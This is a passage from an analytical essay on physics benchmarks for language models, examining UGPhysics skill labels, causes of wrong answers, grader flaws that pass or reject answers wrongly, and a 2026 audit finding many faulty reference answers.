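$$\frac{n^2}{(N-n)(N'-n)} = e^{-w/kT},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If only a small fraction of the atoms have moved and most of the gaps are empty, this becomes

$$n \approx \sqrt{NN'}\,e^{-w/2kT}.$$

The model o1-mini gave this formula. The reference answer, $e^{-w/kT}$, is only the right-hand side of the equation before it. Because $w$ is positive, that expression is always less than 1, so it can't be a number of atoms much larger than 1. The paper nevertheless presents o1-mini's response as an example of flawed reasoning.

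The model made two mistakes in its derivation that canceled out. It left out a term when it approximated the logarithm of the number of arrangements, which should have put an extra factor of $1/e$ into its result, but it then dropped that factor without explanation. If the reference answer had been correct, the grader would have given the derivation full marks despite these mistakes.

A grader that checks each step could catch such mistakes. *PhysReason* (2025), another physics benchmark, grades final answers and reasoning steps separately, and reports that its grading is over 98% accurate. The strongest models it tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, still averaged below 60%. Models did well on basic physics concepts, much as they did on the recall questions in UGPhysics.

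### Skill or difficulty?

The labels may partly sort the questions by difficulty. By definition, a recall question needs no deep reasoning or complex calculation, and GPT-4o's instructions included taking complexity into account. The dataset summary in *UGPhysics* also lists four "difficulty levels", which are probably the four skills under an earlier name, since the paper describes no other four-way division of the questions.

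Differences in the number of steps per question could alone produce a large gap between two categories. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting any single step right, whether the step is remembering a fact or rearranging an equation. It will answer 95% of one-step questions correctly but only about 60% of ten-step questions ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), a gap of 35 points even though it is equally good at every kind of step.

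UGPhysics reports that its worked solutions average 319 tokens, but it does not break that figure down by skill or show how answer types are spread across the skills. The mix of answer types could affect each skill's score, because a model can guess the answer to a true/false question, whereas a question with several answers is marked correct only if all of them are right. Questions require an average of 1.34 answers.

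The subjects are also spread unevenly across skills. Atomic physics accounts for 211 of the 584 recall questions and relativity for only five. Quantum mechanics and classical mechanics together account for 913 of the 2,220 derivations. A recall score therefore reflects knowledge of atoms, nuclei and particles more than knowledge of physics in general.

However, differences in subject account for only roughly four points of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's 26-point gap between recall and derivation. The model scored 64.4% on recall and 38.6% on derivation. If it were equally accurate on every question within a subject, its English subject scores would imply 48.3% on recall and 44.6% on derivation.

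#### Evidence for more than one scale

QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-Math-72B tie on one skill but differ on the others, which suggests that the skill labels measure more than difficulty.

| Skill | QwQ, English | Qwen-Math, English | QwQ, Chinese | Qwen-Math, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | 58.1 | 61.3 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| Laws application | 41.3 | 41.4 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Math derivation | 28.2 | 33.7 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
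| Practical application | 36.5 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 28.6 |

The two models are within 0.2 points of each other on law application in both languages. The mathematics model leads by about six points on derivation, which amounts to well over 100 questions in each language. QwQ leads by about three points on practical application (only 15 or 16 questions).

Some of the derivation gap could still be about length, since QwQ may have run into its token limit more often on derivations.

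In English, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mistral Large answered nearly the same number of recall questions correctly (376 and 378), but the DeepSeek model was five to seven points ahead on each of the other skills. This makes sense if reasoning training improves a model's ability to work out answers more than it improves recall.

The evidence therefore best supports separating recall from the other skills. The effect of mathematics training gives some support for treating derivation as a separate skill. Practical application has the least support because the category is small, its rank among the skills changes with the language, and its definition depends heavily on whether a question describes a real-world situation.

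#### How physics educators classify problems

Physics education researchers were sorting problems by skill long before language models were tested on them. The *Taxonomy of Introductory Physics Problems*, which Raluca Teodorescu and colleagues published in 2013, classifies problems by the kind of knowledge they need and the mental process the solver must carry out with it. The knowledge can be information, such as facts and principles, or a procedure. The processes run from retrieval through comprehension and analysis to using knowledge in a new task.

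UGPhysics combines these two descriptions in one list. "Knowledge" and "laws" are what a solver knows, "derivation" is what a solver does, and "practical" describes the problem's setting, so the car question can belong to more than one category. Its definition of recall also includes understanding, which the taxonomy for introductory physics treats as a separate process.

A check of the labels would be fairly cheap. Two physicists could label the same few hundred questions independently, and then compare their labels with each other's and with GPT-4o's. They would need to allow for agreement by chance, usually with Cohen's kappa:

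$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two people assigned the UGPhysics labels at random, each in the proportions found in the dataset, they would agree on about 31% of questions. An agreement of 70% would therefore give a kappa of only about 0.57. If the physicists often disagreed with each other, the categories themselves would be unclear, and replacing GPT-4o with a better labeler would not help much.

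Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) used the labels to select physics questions that require reasoning for *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. They drew 120 questions at random from derivation, law application and practical application, and left out recall. The labels are probably good enough for that purpose, because recall questions were easier for every model that Xu and colleagues tested.

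However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B got only 10.6% of the selected questions right when it answered without any search. In the original tests, the same model scored about 22% in English and 18% in Chinese on all the questions with those three labels. Chance could explain part of the difference, with only 120 questions, but marking is also a likely cause because Miyamoto and colleagues used different grading software.

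## Whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

A skill score counts wrong answers but doesn't show what caused them. A model can fail a physics question in at least three ways. It may lack a fact or law that the solution needs. It may have the law but set up the problem with the wrong objects, geometry, forces or assumptions. Or it may set up the problem correctly and then make a mistake in the working.

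*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model setting up a problem wrongly. A spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then runs down a quarter-circle of radius $R$ to O and into a region with an electric field. A and B are at the same height, but the model placed B higher than A by $R$. Its energy equation then gave $v_O^2 = -gR$ for the speed at O, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The model removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of rechecking the heights.

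The benchmark would have recorded one wrong answer whether the model had never learned how work relates to energy or had lost a factor of two while solving for the speed. The skill label would not distinguish these errors either, because it describes only the question.

### Sorting wrong answers by hand

The most direct way to find out why a model answered wrongly is to read its working. Xu and colleagues had people sort 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers on UGPhysics by cause. The main causes were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied laws. In mathematics, by contrast, calculation mistakes are a major source of errors.

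The categories are hard to distinguish, though, and some of the 100 "errors" may come from faulty questions. *UGPhysics* reprints one example for each of the three main causes, and two of those examples are doubtful.

o1-mini's answer to the eddy-current brake problem, labelled "wrong application", is a clear model error. But the label covers both a mistake in the set-up, where o1-mini put the field in the wrong part of the disc, and a mistake in the working, where it gave a final formula it had not derived.

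The example of missing knowledge is a question about indium phosphide, a semiconductor. The task is to find the effective mass of a hole (a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge). The question gives a dielectric constant of 9.6, a band gap of $E_g = 1.400$ eV and a value $E_C = 1.386$ eV, which it does not explain. The intended solution treats an electron and a hole as a bound pair, much like a hydrogen atom. If the hole is much lighter than the electron, its mass $m_h$ follows from the pair's binding energy $E_b$:

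$$\frac{m_h}{m_0} \approx \frac{E_b\,\varepsilon_r^2}{13.6\ \text{eV}},$$

where $m_0$ is the mass of a free electron and $\varepsilon_r$ is the dielectric constant.

The o1-mini model used this relation but assumed a binding energy of 0.01 eV, which gave a mass of 0.07 $m_0$. If 1.386 eV is the energy at which light creates the bound pair, the binding energy is $1.400 - 1.386 = 0.014$ eV and the mass is about 0.095 $m_0$. The model therefore applied the right law but did not work out what $E_C$ meant in this question, where the symbol does not have its normal meaning of the bottom of the conduction band. The question also makes holes much lighter than electrons, although they are heavier in real indium phosphide.

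The example of flawed reasoning is the crystal-defect problem, whose reference answer is not a possible number of atoms. Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 100 answers have such problems. Xu and colleagues do not report how often two people sorting the same answer agreed on the cause of the error.

### Supplying the facts

Researchers can test why a model got a question wrong by changing one thing and checking whether the answer changes. If the model answers correctly once it is given the relevant facts, missing knowledge probably played a part in the error.

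Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, built a test of this kind, called KRUX. It has three steps:

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, receives that reasoning and turns it into a list of short, general facts. It leaves out anything specific to the question. One such fact is that hyperfine structure in electron paramagnetic resonance spectra comes from interactions between unpaired electrons and nuclear spins.
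3. The researchers put the list in front of the original question and give both to the model under test.

They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reasoning versions they made by training these models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Each version was trained on about 462,000 mathematics examples, about 512,000 science examples, or both.

The questions came from three tests. GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, of which 187 are on physics. A shortened version of MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, has 1,400 questions, of which 200 are on physics. The third test is a selection from LabBench, which covers laboratory biology and has no physics questions. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of the facts by subject, so the results concern science in general more than physics.

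The table shows accuracy in percent. "Own facts" come from the tested model's own reasoning, and "R1 facts" from DeepSeek-R1's. The reasoning version here is the one trained on both mathematics and science.

| Model and test | Ordinary, own facts | Ordinary, R1 facts | Reasoning, own facts | Reasoning, R1 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.2 | 47.2 | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.1 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
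| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen, LabBench | 30.9 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama, LabBench | 34.4 | 42.3 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

Facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised every score. On GPQA and LabBench, the ordinary models given these facts scored higher than all the reasoning versions that had no outside facts. Li and colleagues report this lead as 10% or more in relative terms; the lead over the best reasoning version was four to six percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, however, the ordinary Qwen model with R1 facts was only two points ahead of its best reasoning version, and the ordinary Llama model with R1 facts was three points behind its own.

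The reasoning versions also improved when given the same facts. When both versions had the R1 facts, the reasoning version beat its ordinary counterpart in 17 of 18 comparisons and nearly tied in the other. This means the ordinary models lacked something besides knowledge.

On GPQA, the gain from combining the facts with reasoning training was close to the sum of their separate gains. For Llama, the facts alone added 14.5 points, reasoning training alone added 10.4, and the two together added 25.7. On MMLU-Pro, both models gained about four points less from the combination than the sum of the separate gains, so either one alone was probably enough for some questions there.

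#### Missing facts or facts not recalled

A model that scores higher when given the relevant facts may have already learned them but failed to recall them. To check, Li and colleagues turned facts into simple multiple-choice questions, such as one on what causes hyperfine structure.

These facts came from the reasoning of the versions trained only on mathematics. On the facts drawn from GPQA questions, the ordinary Qwen model got 72.3% right and its mathematics version 73.0%. The ordinary Llama model got 70.9% right and its mathematics version 68.9%. Mathematics training had therefore added few, if any, of these facts.

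Yet the ordinary Qwen model scored higher on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the mathematics version's reasoning (63.7%) than when given facts from its own (59.0%). This is most likely because a model trained to reason at length retrieves more of its stored knowledge. Knowledge and reasoning are therefore hard to separate, since better reasoning can fix a failure that looks like missing knowledge.

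#### Facts as hints

Choosing the right facts is part of solving a problem. Giving a student only the three laws that a question needs is also a strong hint about the method. Some of the gain in KRUX could come from such hints.

Li and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro by mixing each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The ordinary Qwen model's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The hint therefore accounted for some of the gain, but more than half remained without it being as strong. The mixed list still contained the right facts, so it probably still gave some hint.

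The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the list. On GPQA, the ordinary Qwen model gained 13.0 points when DeepSeek-R1 extracted the facts and 8.5 when a Qwen3 model extracted them from the same kind of reasoning. KRUX is therefore good evidence that poor access to facts causes some of small models' errors, but it does not measure exactly what share.

### More thinking with the same knowledge

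The opposite experiment keeps a model's knowledge fixed and lets it reason for longer. Li and colleagues did this with several leading models of 2025, using a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Their tests included 2,326 UGPhysics questions, with at most 200 from each subject and none labeled as recall.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
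| o3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| o4-mini | 57.7 | 62.2 |
| o3-mini | 56.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.4 | 53.2 |

More thinking raised scores by less than five points, even though high effort cost three to twelve times as much per question across the whole set of science tests. At high effort, GPT-5 still failed about a third of the questions. Those failures could come from missing knowledge, a wrong set-up that more thinking did not correct, or a faulty question or grader.

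From all their science tests, Li and colleagues also collected the 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini failed at low reasoning effort and solved at high effort. Of these, 196 came from UGPhysics. The researchers read a sample of 80 and attributed 90% of the low-effort failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect, because they had picked questions that the same model could solve without new information. The 90% figure is weak evidence about the questions that the models failed at both settings.

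### Before and after reasoning training

*UGPhysics* also reports scores on physics questions alone for a much larger model than those in KRUX, before and after DeepSeek trained it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows the English scores in percent for the original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the trained version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

| Skill (questions) | Before | After | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
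|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall (584) | 59.3 | 64.4 | 5.1 | 30 |
| Laws application (1,957) | 37.7 | 49.4 | 11.7 | 229 |
| Math derivation (2,220) | 28.5 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 224 |
| Practical application (553) | 34.5 | 43.0 | 8.5 | 47 |

Recall gained the least, as one would expect if the training mainly improved reasoning. This was also true in Chinese, where recall gained 5.1 points and the other skills gained 7.0 to 11.5.

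But recall started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve. Before the training, the model got 238 recall questions wrong, and a net gain of 30 is 13% of them. By the same measure, the gain was 13% for practical application, 14% for derivation and 19% for law application, so only law application improved clearly more than the others.

The ratio of right to wrong answers, another fair measure, rose by 24% for recall, 43% for practical application, 58% for derivation and 61% for law application, so recall is again clearly last. Whether reasoning training does less for recall therefore depends partly on how one measures improvement.

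The reasoning model also had twice the token limit of the original Llama model, so some of the gain might come from the higher limit, especially on long derivations. The effect may be small, because the worked solutions are on average far shorter than either limit. A fairer test would give both models the same limit and count the unfinished answers.

DeepSeek-R1's outputs contain facts and worked methods as well as long reasoning, so the Llama model may have learned some physics from them, which would help on every skill, including recall. The mathematics-only training in KRUX is less likely to have taught physics, but Li and colleagues used much smaller models.

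### Separating the set-up from the working

None of these comparisons separates a wrong physical model from a mistake in the calculation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, tried to do so by giving one small model set-ups of different quality. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, attempted the same 400 problems three times:

- With no set-up, it solved 72 (18.0%).
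- With a set-up that it had written itself, it solved 80 (20.0%).
- With a set-up from a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Flash, it solved 154 (38.5%).

The same model did the final working each time, so the better set-up explains why its score more than doubled. The score changed little when the model wrote out its own set-up, which suggests that the content of the set-up mattered more than the extra step of writing one.

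These set-ups also gave the model any relevant law it did not know. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, a set-up lists the target quantity, the constraints, the relevant laws and the equations that connect the variables. The result therefore shows the combined effect of choosing the right laws, applying them to the situation and writing the equations.

Even with this help, the small model failed 246 of the 400 problems, a quarter fewer than the 328 it failed originally. Some of the supplied set-ups may have been wrong, but many of the remaining failures were probably mistakes in the working.

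Zhang and colleagues then trained models to write a physical model before calculating, and rewarded them for its quality. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors the successful ones. On problems from PhysReason, the benchmark that marks individual steps, the new method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 17.3% to 22.9% and the 7B version from 28.7% to 32.1%. A newer, stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 54.0% to 53.3%.

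The newer model's behavior suggests why. In 62% of 500 sampled answers, it used words such as "wait" or "verify", which often mark a return to an earlier step. After the first stage of the new training, the share fell to 1%. The trained model did better than the original when both were limited to about 1,000 tokens, but the original nearly caught up when longer answers were allowed. A model that can correct its own wrong set-up probably gains less from learning to write a good one first, so results from small models may not carry over to frontier models.

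The gains also differed by subject. For the 7B model, the full training raised accuracy over the untrained version by 7.3 points in mechanics and 6.7 in electrodynamics, but only 4.2 in optics and 3.5 in thermodynamics. Zhang and colleagues point out that many problems in mechanics and electrodynamics depend on identifying the objects first, then the forces, fields and constraints between them. This is consistent with the larger gains in those two subjects, but they did not test the explanation separately.

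#### Rewarding each part separately

Yang and colleagues trained models with different rewards for the set-up and the working, which each model wrote in separate blocks. One program measured how well the laws, assumptions and links between equations in the set-up matched those in a correct model of the problem. Another turned the working into computer code and tested, for example, whether energy was conserved and whether the result changed in the right direction when an input changed.

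The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL with each reward separately, adding a small reward for a correct final answer in every run. The table shows the percentage of PhysReason question parts that the models answered correctly.

| Category | 8B, set-up reward | 8B, working reward | 4B, set-up reward | 4B, working reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 60.7 |
| Easy | 48.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 51.4 |
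| Medium | 39.8 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 30.5 |
| Difficult | 17.6 | 24.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Overall | 44.0 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 42.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that errors on difficult problems come mainly from the working, because these problems need long chains of steps. The 8B model's results support this, with a lead of 6.6 points for the working reward, but the lead is only 0.8 points in the 4B model. The researchers also argue that the set-up reward helps most when the main task is choosing the right law, citing the 4B model's score on knowledge questions. But the 8B model did better on those questions with the working reward.

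On medium problems, the set-up reward did better at both sizes, by 3.5 and 5.5 points. The test set was about a tenth of PhysReason's 1,200 problems, spread over four categories, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Using both rewards together gave the best overall scores, 47.9% for the 8B model and 44.8% for the 4B model, compared with 32.8% and 30.4% when only the final answer was rewarded. Training with either reward alone was also much better than rewarding only the final answer. Combining the two added only a small further gain, which suggests that they corrected many of the same failures.

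## When the reference answer or the grader is wrong

Sorting wrong answers by cause makes sense only if the answers are wrong. Ansari and colleagues, whose 2026 audit checked this for several physics benchmarks, distinguish three reasons why a model can lose a mark:

- A benchmark error is a defect in the question or its reference answer. The reference answer may be wrong, or the question may contradict itself, be ambiguous, or leave out an assumption that the solver needs and can't infer.
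- A grader error occurs when the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejects it.
- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer.

If the question is defective, the case counts as a benchmark error even when the model's answer is also wrong.

### How the UGPhysics grader can pass a wrong answer

Automatic marking is unreliable in physics. *UGPhysics* cites a 12% error rate in marking the physics problems in OlympiadBench, an earlier set of competition questions. It therefore uses GPT-4o to review the answers that its fixed rules reject.

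Suppose the reference answer is 0.055 s. The model is instructed to leave the unit out of its final answer, so if it works in milliseconds, it writes 55. Because powers of ten don't count under the rules, the two numbers match and the model rightly gets the mark.

However, a model that answers 0.55 s, off by a factor of ten, also gets the mark, and its answer never reaches GPT-4o. Power-of-ten mistakes are common in physics, for example when someone forgets to convert centimeters to meters.

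The rules can also reject a correct number. For example, 0.0999 and 0.1000 differ by only 0.1%, but the rules treat them as very different because in scientific notation they begin with 9.99 and 1.00. GPT-4o can correct the mistake in this case.

For formulas, the rules delete physical constants from both answers before comparing them. This makes sense for constants such as $\hbar$ or $c$, which physicists often leave out by choosing units in which they equal 1. But the list of 25 constants in *UGPhysics* also includes the masses of the electron and the proton. The kinetic energy of an electron with momentum $p$ is $p^2/2m_e$. A model that used the proton's mass by mistake would answer $p^2/2m_p$, which is too small by a factor of about 1,836. Deleting the masses turns both formulas into $p^2/2$.

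Several symbols on the list have other common meanings. For example, $k$ can be Boltzmann's constant or the stiffness of a spring, and $R$ can be the gas constant or a resistance. The paper does not explain how the program determines which meaning applies.

The grader has two further problems with questions that have several answers. If a response contains the wrong number of answers, the grader fails it without sending it to GPT-4o. The pseudocode printed in the paper also resets its record of a match before checking each answer, so the rules accept or reject the response based only on the last answer. According to the paper's text, every answer must match, so the error may be only in the printed version.

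#### What 98 out of 100 measures

The grader agreed with human markers on 98 of 100 responses. This is a good result, but the markers judged whether each response matched the reference answer, without checking that the reference answer was right. A grader that correctly applied a wrong reference answer would therefore count as correct.

The sample of 100 is also small, so with two disagreements the grader's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. *UGPhysics* does not report whether the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one in each case.

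### A correct answer presented as flawed reasoning

In the crystal-defect problem described earlier, the error is in the benchmark, though the paper presents it as the model's. The task is to find the most probable number $n$ of displaced atoms in a crystal with $N$ atoms, $N$ normal positions and $N'$ gaps, where each displacement takes energy $w$.

The full derivation starts from the number of possible arrangements:

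$$\Omega = \binom{N}{n}\binom{N'}{n} = \frac{N!}{n!\,(N-n)!}\;\frac{N'!}{n!\,(N'-n)!}.$$

Displacing atoms costs energy but makes more arrangements possible. The most probable $n$ is the one that minimizes the free energy, $F = nw - kT\ln\Omega$. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation gives $\ln m! \approx m\ln m - m$, and therefore

$$\ln\Omega \approx N\ln N + N'\ln N' - 2n\ln n - (N-n)\ln(N-n) - (N'-n)\ln(N'-n).$$

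Setting the derivative of $F$ with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$\frac{w}{kT} = \ln\frac{(N-n)(N'-n)}{n^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n^2}{(N-n)(N'-n)} = e^{-w/kT}.$$

When $n$ is much smaller than $N$ and $N'$, the denominator is close to $NN'$, so

$$n \approx \sqrt{NN'}\,e^{-w/2kT}.$$

This was o1-mini's answer. The reference answer is $e^{-w/kT}$.

#### The paper's corrections

*UGPhysics* prints two corrections inside the model's working. One replaces $\binom{N}{n}$ with $\binom{N}{N-n}$, which is the same number, because choosing which $n$ positions to empty also decides which $N-n$ stay full. With five positions, there are ten ways to choose two and ten ways to choose three.

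The other correction replaces the model's condition for the most probable $n$ with one that uses Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding a maximum under constraints. This condition is

$$\delta\ln\Omega - \alpha\,(\delta N_1 + \delta N_2) - \beta\,(\varepsilon_1\,\delta N_1 + \varepsilon_2\,\delta N_2) = 0,$$

where $N_1 = N-n$ atoms have energy $\varepsilon_1$, $N_2 = n$ atoms have energy $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_1 + w$, and $\beta = 1/kT$. Every atom that leaves a normal position enters a gap, so $\delta N_1 = -\delta N_2$ and the term with $\alpha$ vanishes. What remains is $\delta\ln\Omega = (w/kT)\,\delta n$, which is the condition that o1-mini had used.

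So both corrections replace a correct line with an equivalent one. The model did make two mistakes, which canceled out, but the paper marks neither.

#### Checking against textbooks

Course notes from several universities give the same answer as the model. Suzuki (2017), in *Frenkel-type and Schottky-type defects*, solves almost the same problem with the same symbols and cites standard textbooks by Charles Kittel and Ryogo Kubo. Suzuki derives the exact relation above, then the square-root formula, and explains that the energy is halved because the empty positions and the displaced atoms are distributed independently and each contributes to the entropy. Notes from Kiel University and the University of Siegen also have the square root and the halved energy.

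MIT's *Interstitial Atoms* (2013) adds the check that more atoms should move into a crystal's gaps when there are more gaps, because the atoms can then be arranged in more ways. The model's formula grows with $N'$, but the reference answer contains neither $N$ nor $N'$.

For $N = N' = 10^{23}$, $w = 1$ eV and a temperature of 1,000 K, $w/kT \approx 11.6$. The correct formula then gives about $3 \times 10^{20}$ displaced atoms, while the reference answer gives 0.000009. Even if the reference answer were meant as the fraction of atoms displaced, it would be too small by a factor of about 330.

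The solution in the exercise book may have ended with the exact relation, and the team may have lost the left-hand side when it separated the answer from the solution. GPT-4o had the problem and the worked solution when it reviewed the rejected response, but its task was to compare the response with the reference answer, so it upheld the rejection.

### How the audit worked

One bad question among 5,520 would not matter much. Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, published an audit of six benchmarks in September 2026 to find out how common such cases are. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed the answers that the original grader had rejected.

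UGPhysics was one of these four, and the other three were:

- PHYBench, whose problems range from high school to Physics Olympiad level
- PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems
- HLE-Physics, the physics part of a very difficult expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam

The team had GPT-5.6-Sol answer 502 text-only questions from these tests. The model got one attempt at each question from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics and up to five at each question from the other two tests, stopping once the grader accepted an answer. The graders accepted an answer to 252 questions and rejected every attempt at the other 250.

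PhD students in physics then reviewed one rejected response to each of the 250 questions. They chose an area of expertise and could skip questions outside it. For each case, they saw the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, and then assigned one of the three labels.

| Test | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
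|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The reviewers attributed 12 of the 250 rejections, or 5%, to the model. They confirmed that the model's answer was correct in the 95 cases of grader error. In cases of benchmark error, the model's answer could also have been wrong, so more than 5% of the rejected answers may have been incorrect.

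The 5% also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose 18 of 100 questions are so faulty that a good answer earns no mark. If a model fails 5% of the 82 sound questions, it will have about 22 answers rejected, about 82% of them because of faulty questions. If it fails half of the sound questions, it will have 59 answers rejected, only 31% of them because of faulty questions.

The faults found in the audit therefore don't explain most of the low scores from 2025. The best model at the time, o1-mini, failed about 50 of every 100 UGPhysics questions. Even if 18 of those failures came from faulty questions, about 32 would remain, and grader errors would probably explain only a few of them.

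### What was wrong with the questions and the graders

#### UGPhysics

Most of the flaws in UGPhysics were in the questions and reference answers. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a particle on a spring with friction proportional to its speed. The question asks whether the particle could ever return to its equilibrium position faster with a friction coefficient $r$ below a value $r_0$ than with $r = r_0$. The reference answer is no, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes.

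The printed question never defines $r_0$. It is presumably the critical value, the lowest friction at which the particle doesn't swing back and forth. If someone pulls the particle out to $x_0$ and releases it from rest, then at critical friction its position is

$$x(t) = x_0\,(1 + \omega_0 t)\,e^{-\omega_0 t}, \qquad \omega_0 = \sqrt{k/m},$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $m$ is the particle's mass. This gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. With less friction, the particle passes through the equilibrium position after a finite time, so the model was right. The reference answer makes sense only if "return" means settling at equilibrium without overshooting, as one reviewer suggested the author may have intended.

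Only three of the 22 rejections were grader errors, probably because a language model reviews answers that fail the rule-based check. The audit replaced GPT-4o with a newer model for this review, so the original grader may have rejected more correct answers.

#### PHYBench

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a curation process designed "to eliminate flawed items". The reviewers still found 13 benchmark errors in the 100 questions with published answers. One was in a question about two spacecraft, where the reference answer is a long expression that simplifies to zero.

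The grader caused far more problems. It measures how many changes would turn the model's expression into the reference expression, and gives partial credit for a near match. Ansari and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it got the full score.

On one question, the grader gave the model a score of zero for an answer equal to the reference answer. The question asks for the tension in a rope that holds together three balls supporting a fourth, where each ball has weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the reference answer is $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second.

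The grader rejected a correct answer to 40 of the 87 questions that remained after the reviewers removed the faulty ones. This also casts doubt on the original results. Qiu and colleagues reported 36.9% accuracy for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 61.9% for human experts. The model's true accuracy may have been considerably higher, but the audit did not re-mark its answers. The human score could also be too low if the same program marked the experts' answers.

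#### PRISM-Physics

On PRISM-Physics, whenever an answer was marked wrong, the error was in the benchmark or the grader. One multiple-choice question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives no distance, speed or other measurement. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds, while GPT-5.6-Sol replied that there wasn't enough information.

In another question, about an Olympic diver slowing down underwater, the grader gave the model no marks even though its answers to all four parts were equivalent to the reference answers. The differences were trivial, such as writing $bx/m$ instead of $\frac{b}{m}x$.

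### How much scores rose because of dropped questions

After the review, Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from these tests and ran the models again. The table shows mean@4, in percent, before and after the change for GPT-5.6-Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Test (questions kept) | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (82 of 100) | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 78.3 → 87.8 |
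| PHYBench (87 of 100) | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 39.5 → 87.6 |
| PRISM-Physics (74 of 100) | 13.0 → 94.6 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 7.5 → 84.8 |

The obvious objection is that removing only questions marked wrong must raise a score. In the audit run, GPT-5.6-Sol had 78 of 100 answers accepted on UGPhysics. Dropping 18 of the 22 rejected questions raises its score from 78% to 95.1% (78 of 82), even though its answers stay the same.

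This effect varies greatly between tests. The next table shows the results based on the answers accepted in the audit run, then with the faulty questions removed, and then also with wrongly rejected answers counted as correct.

| Test | Accepted in audit run | Faulty questions dropped | Grader errors also corrected | Mean@4 in new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 78.0 | 95.1 | 98.8 | 92.1 |
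| PHYBench | 44.0 | 50.6 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26.0 | 35.1 | 100.0 | 94.6 |

Dropping questions raises scores on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics by less than ten points, and most of the total improvement comes from correcting the grading. The objection is much stronger for UGPhysics, where dropping questions accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The new run is a fairer measure than the recalculated figures because the model had to answer the remaining questions again. Its scores were five to seven points lower. On UGPhysics, the grader accepted 302 of 328 new attempts (92%), so the single model error among the 22 audited cases doesn't mean the model gets only 1% of sound questions wrong.

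The run after the audit also used different instructions for the models and a language model to grade every test, so either change could account for some of the difference in scores.

#### What happens to the dropped questions

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the before and after scores come from different sets of questions. They reply that the model had solved many of the dropped questions correctly and only the reference answers were wrong, so the dropped questions were not simply ones it couldn't do. The crystal-defect problem shows how this can happen, but the paper gives no count of such cases.

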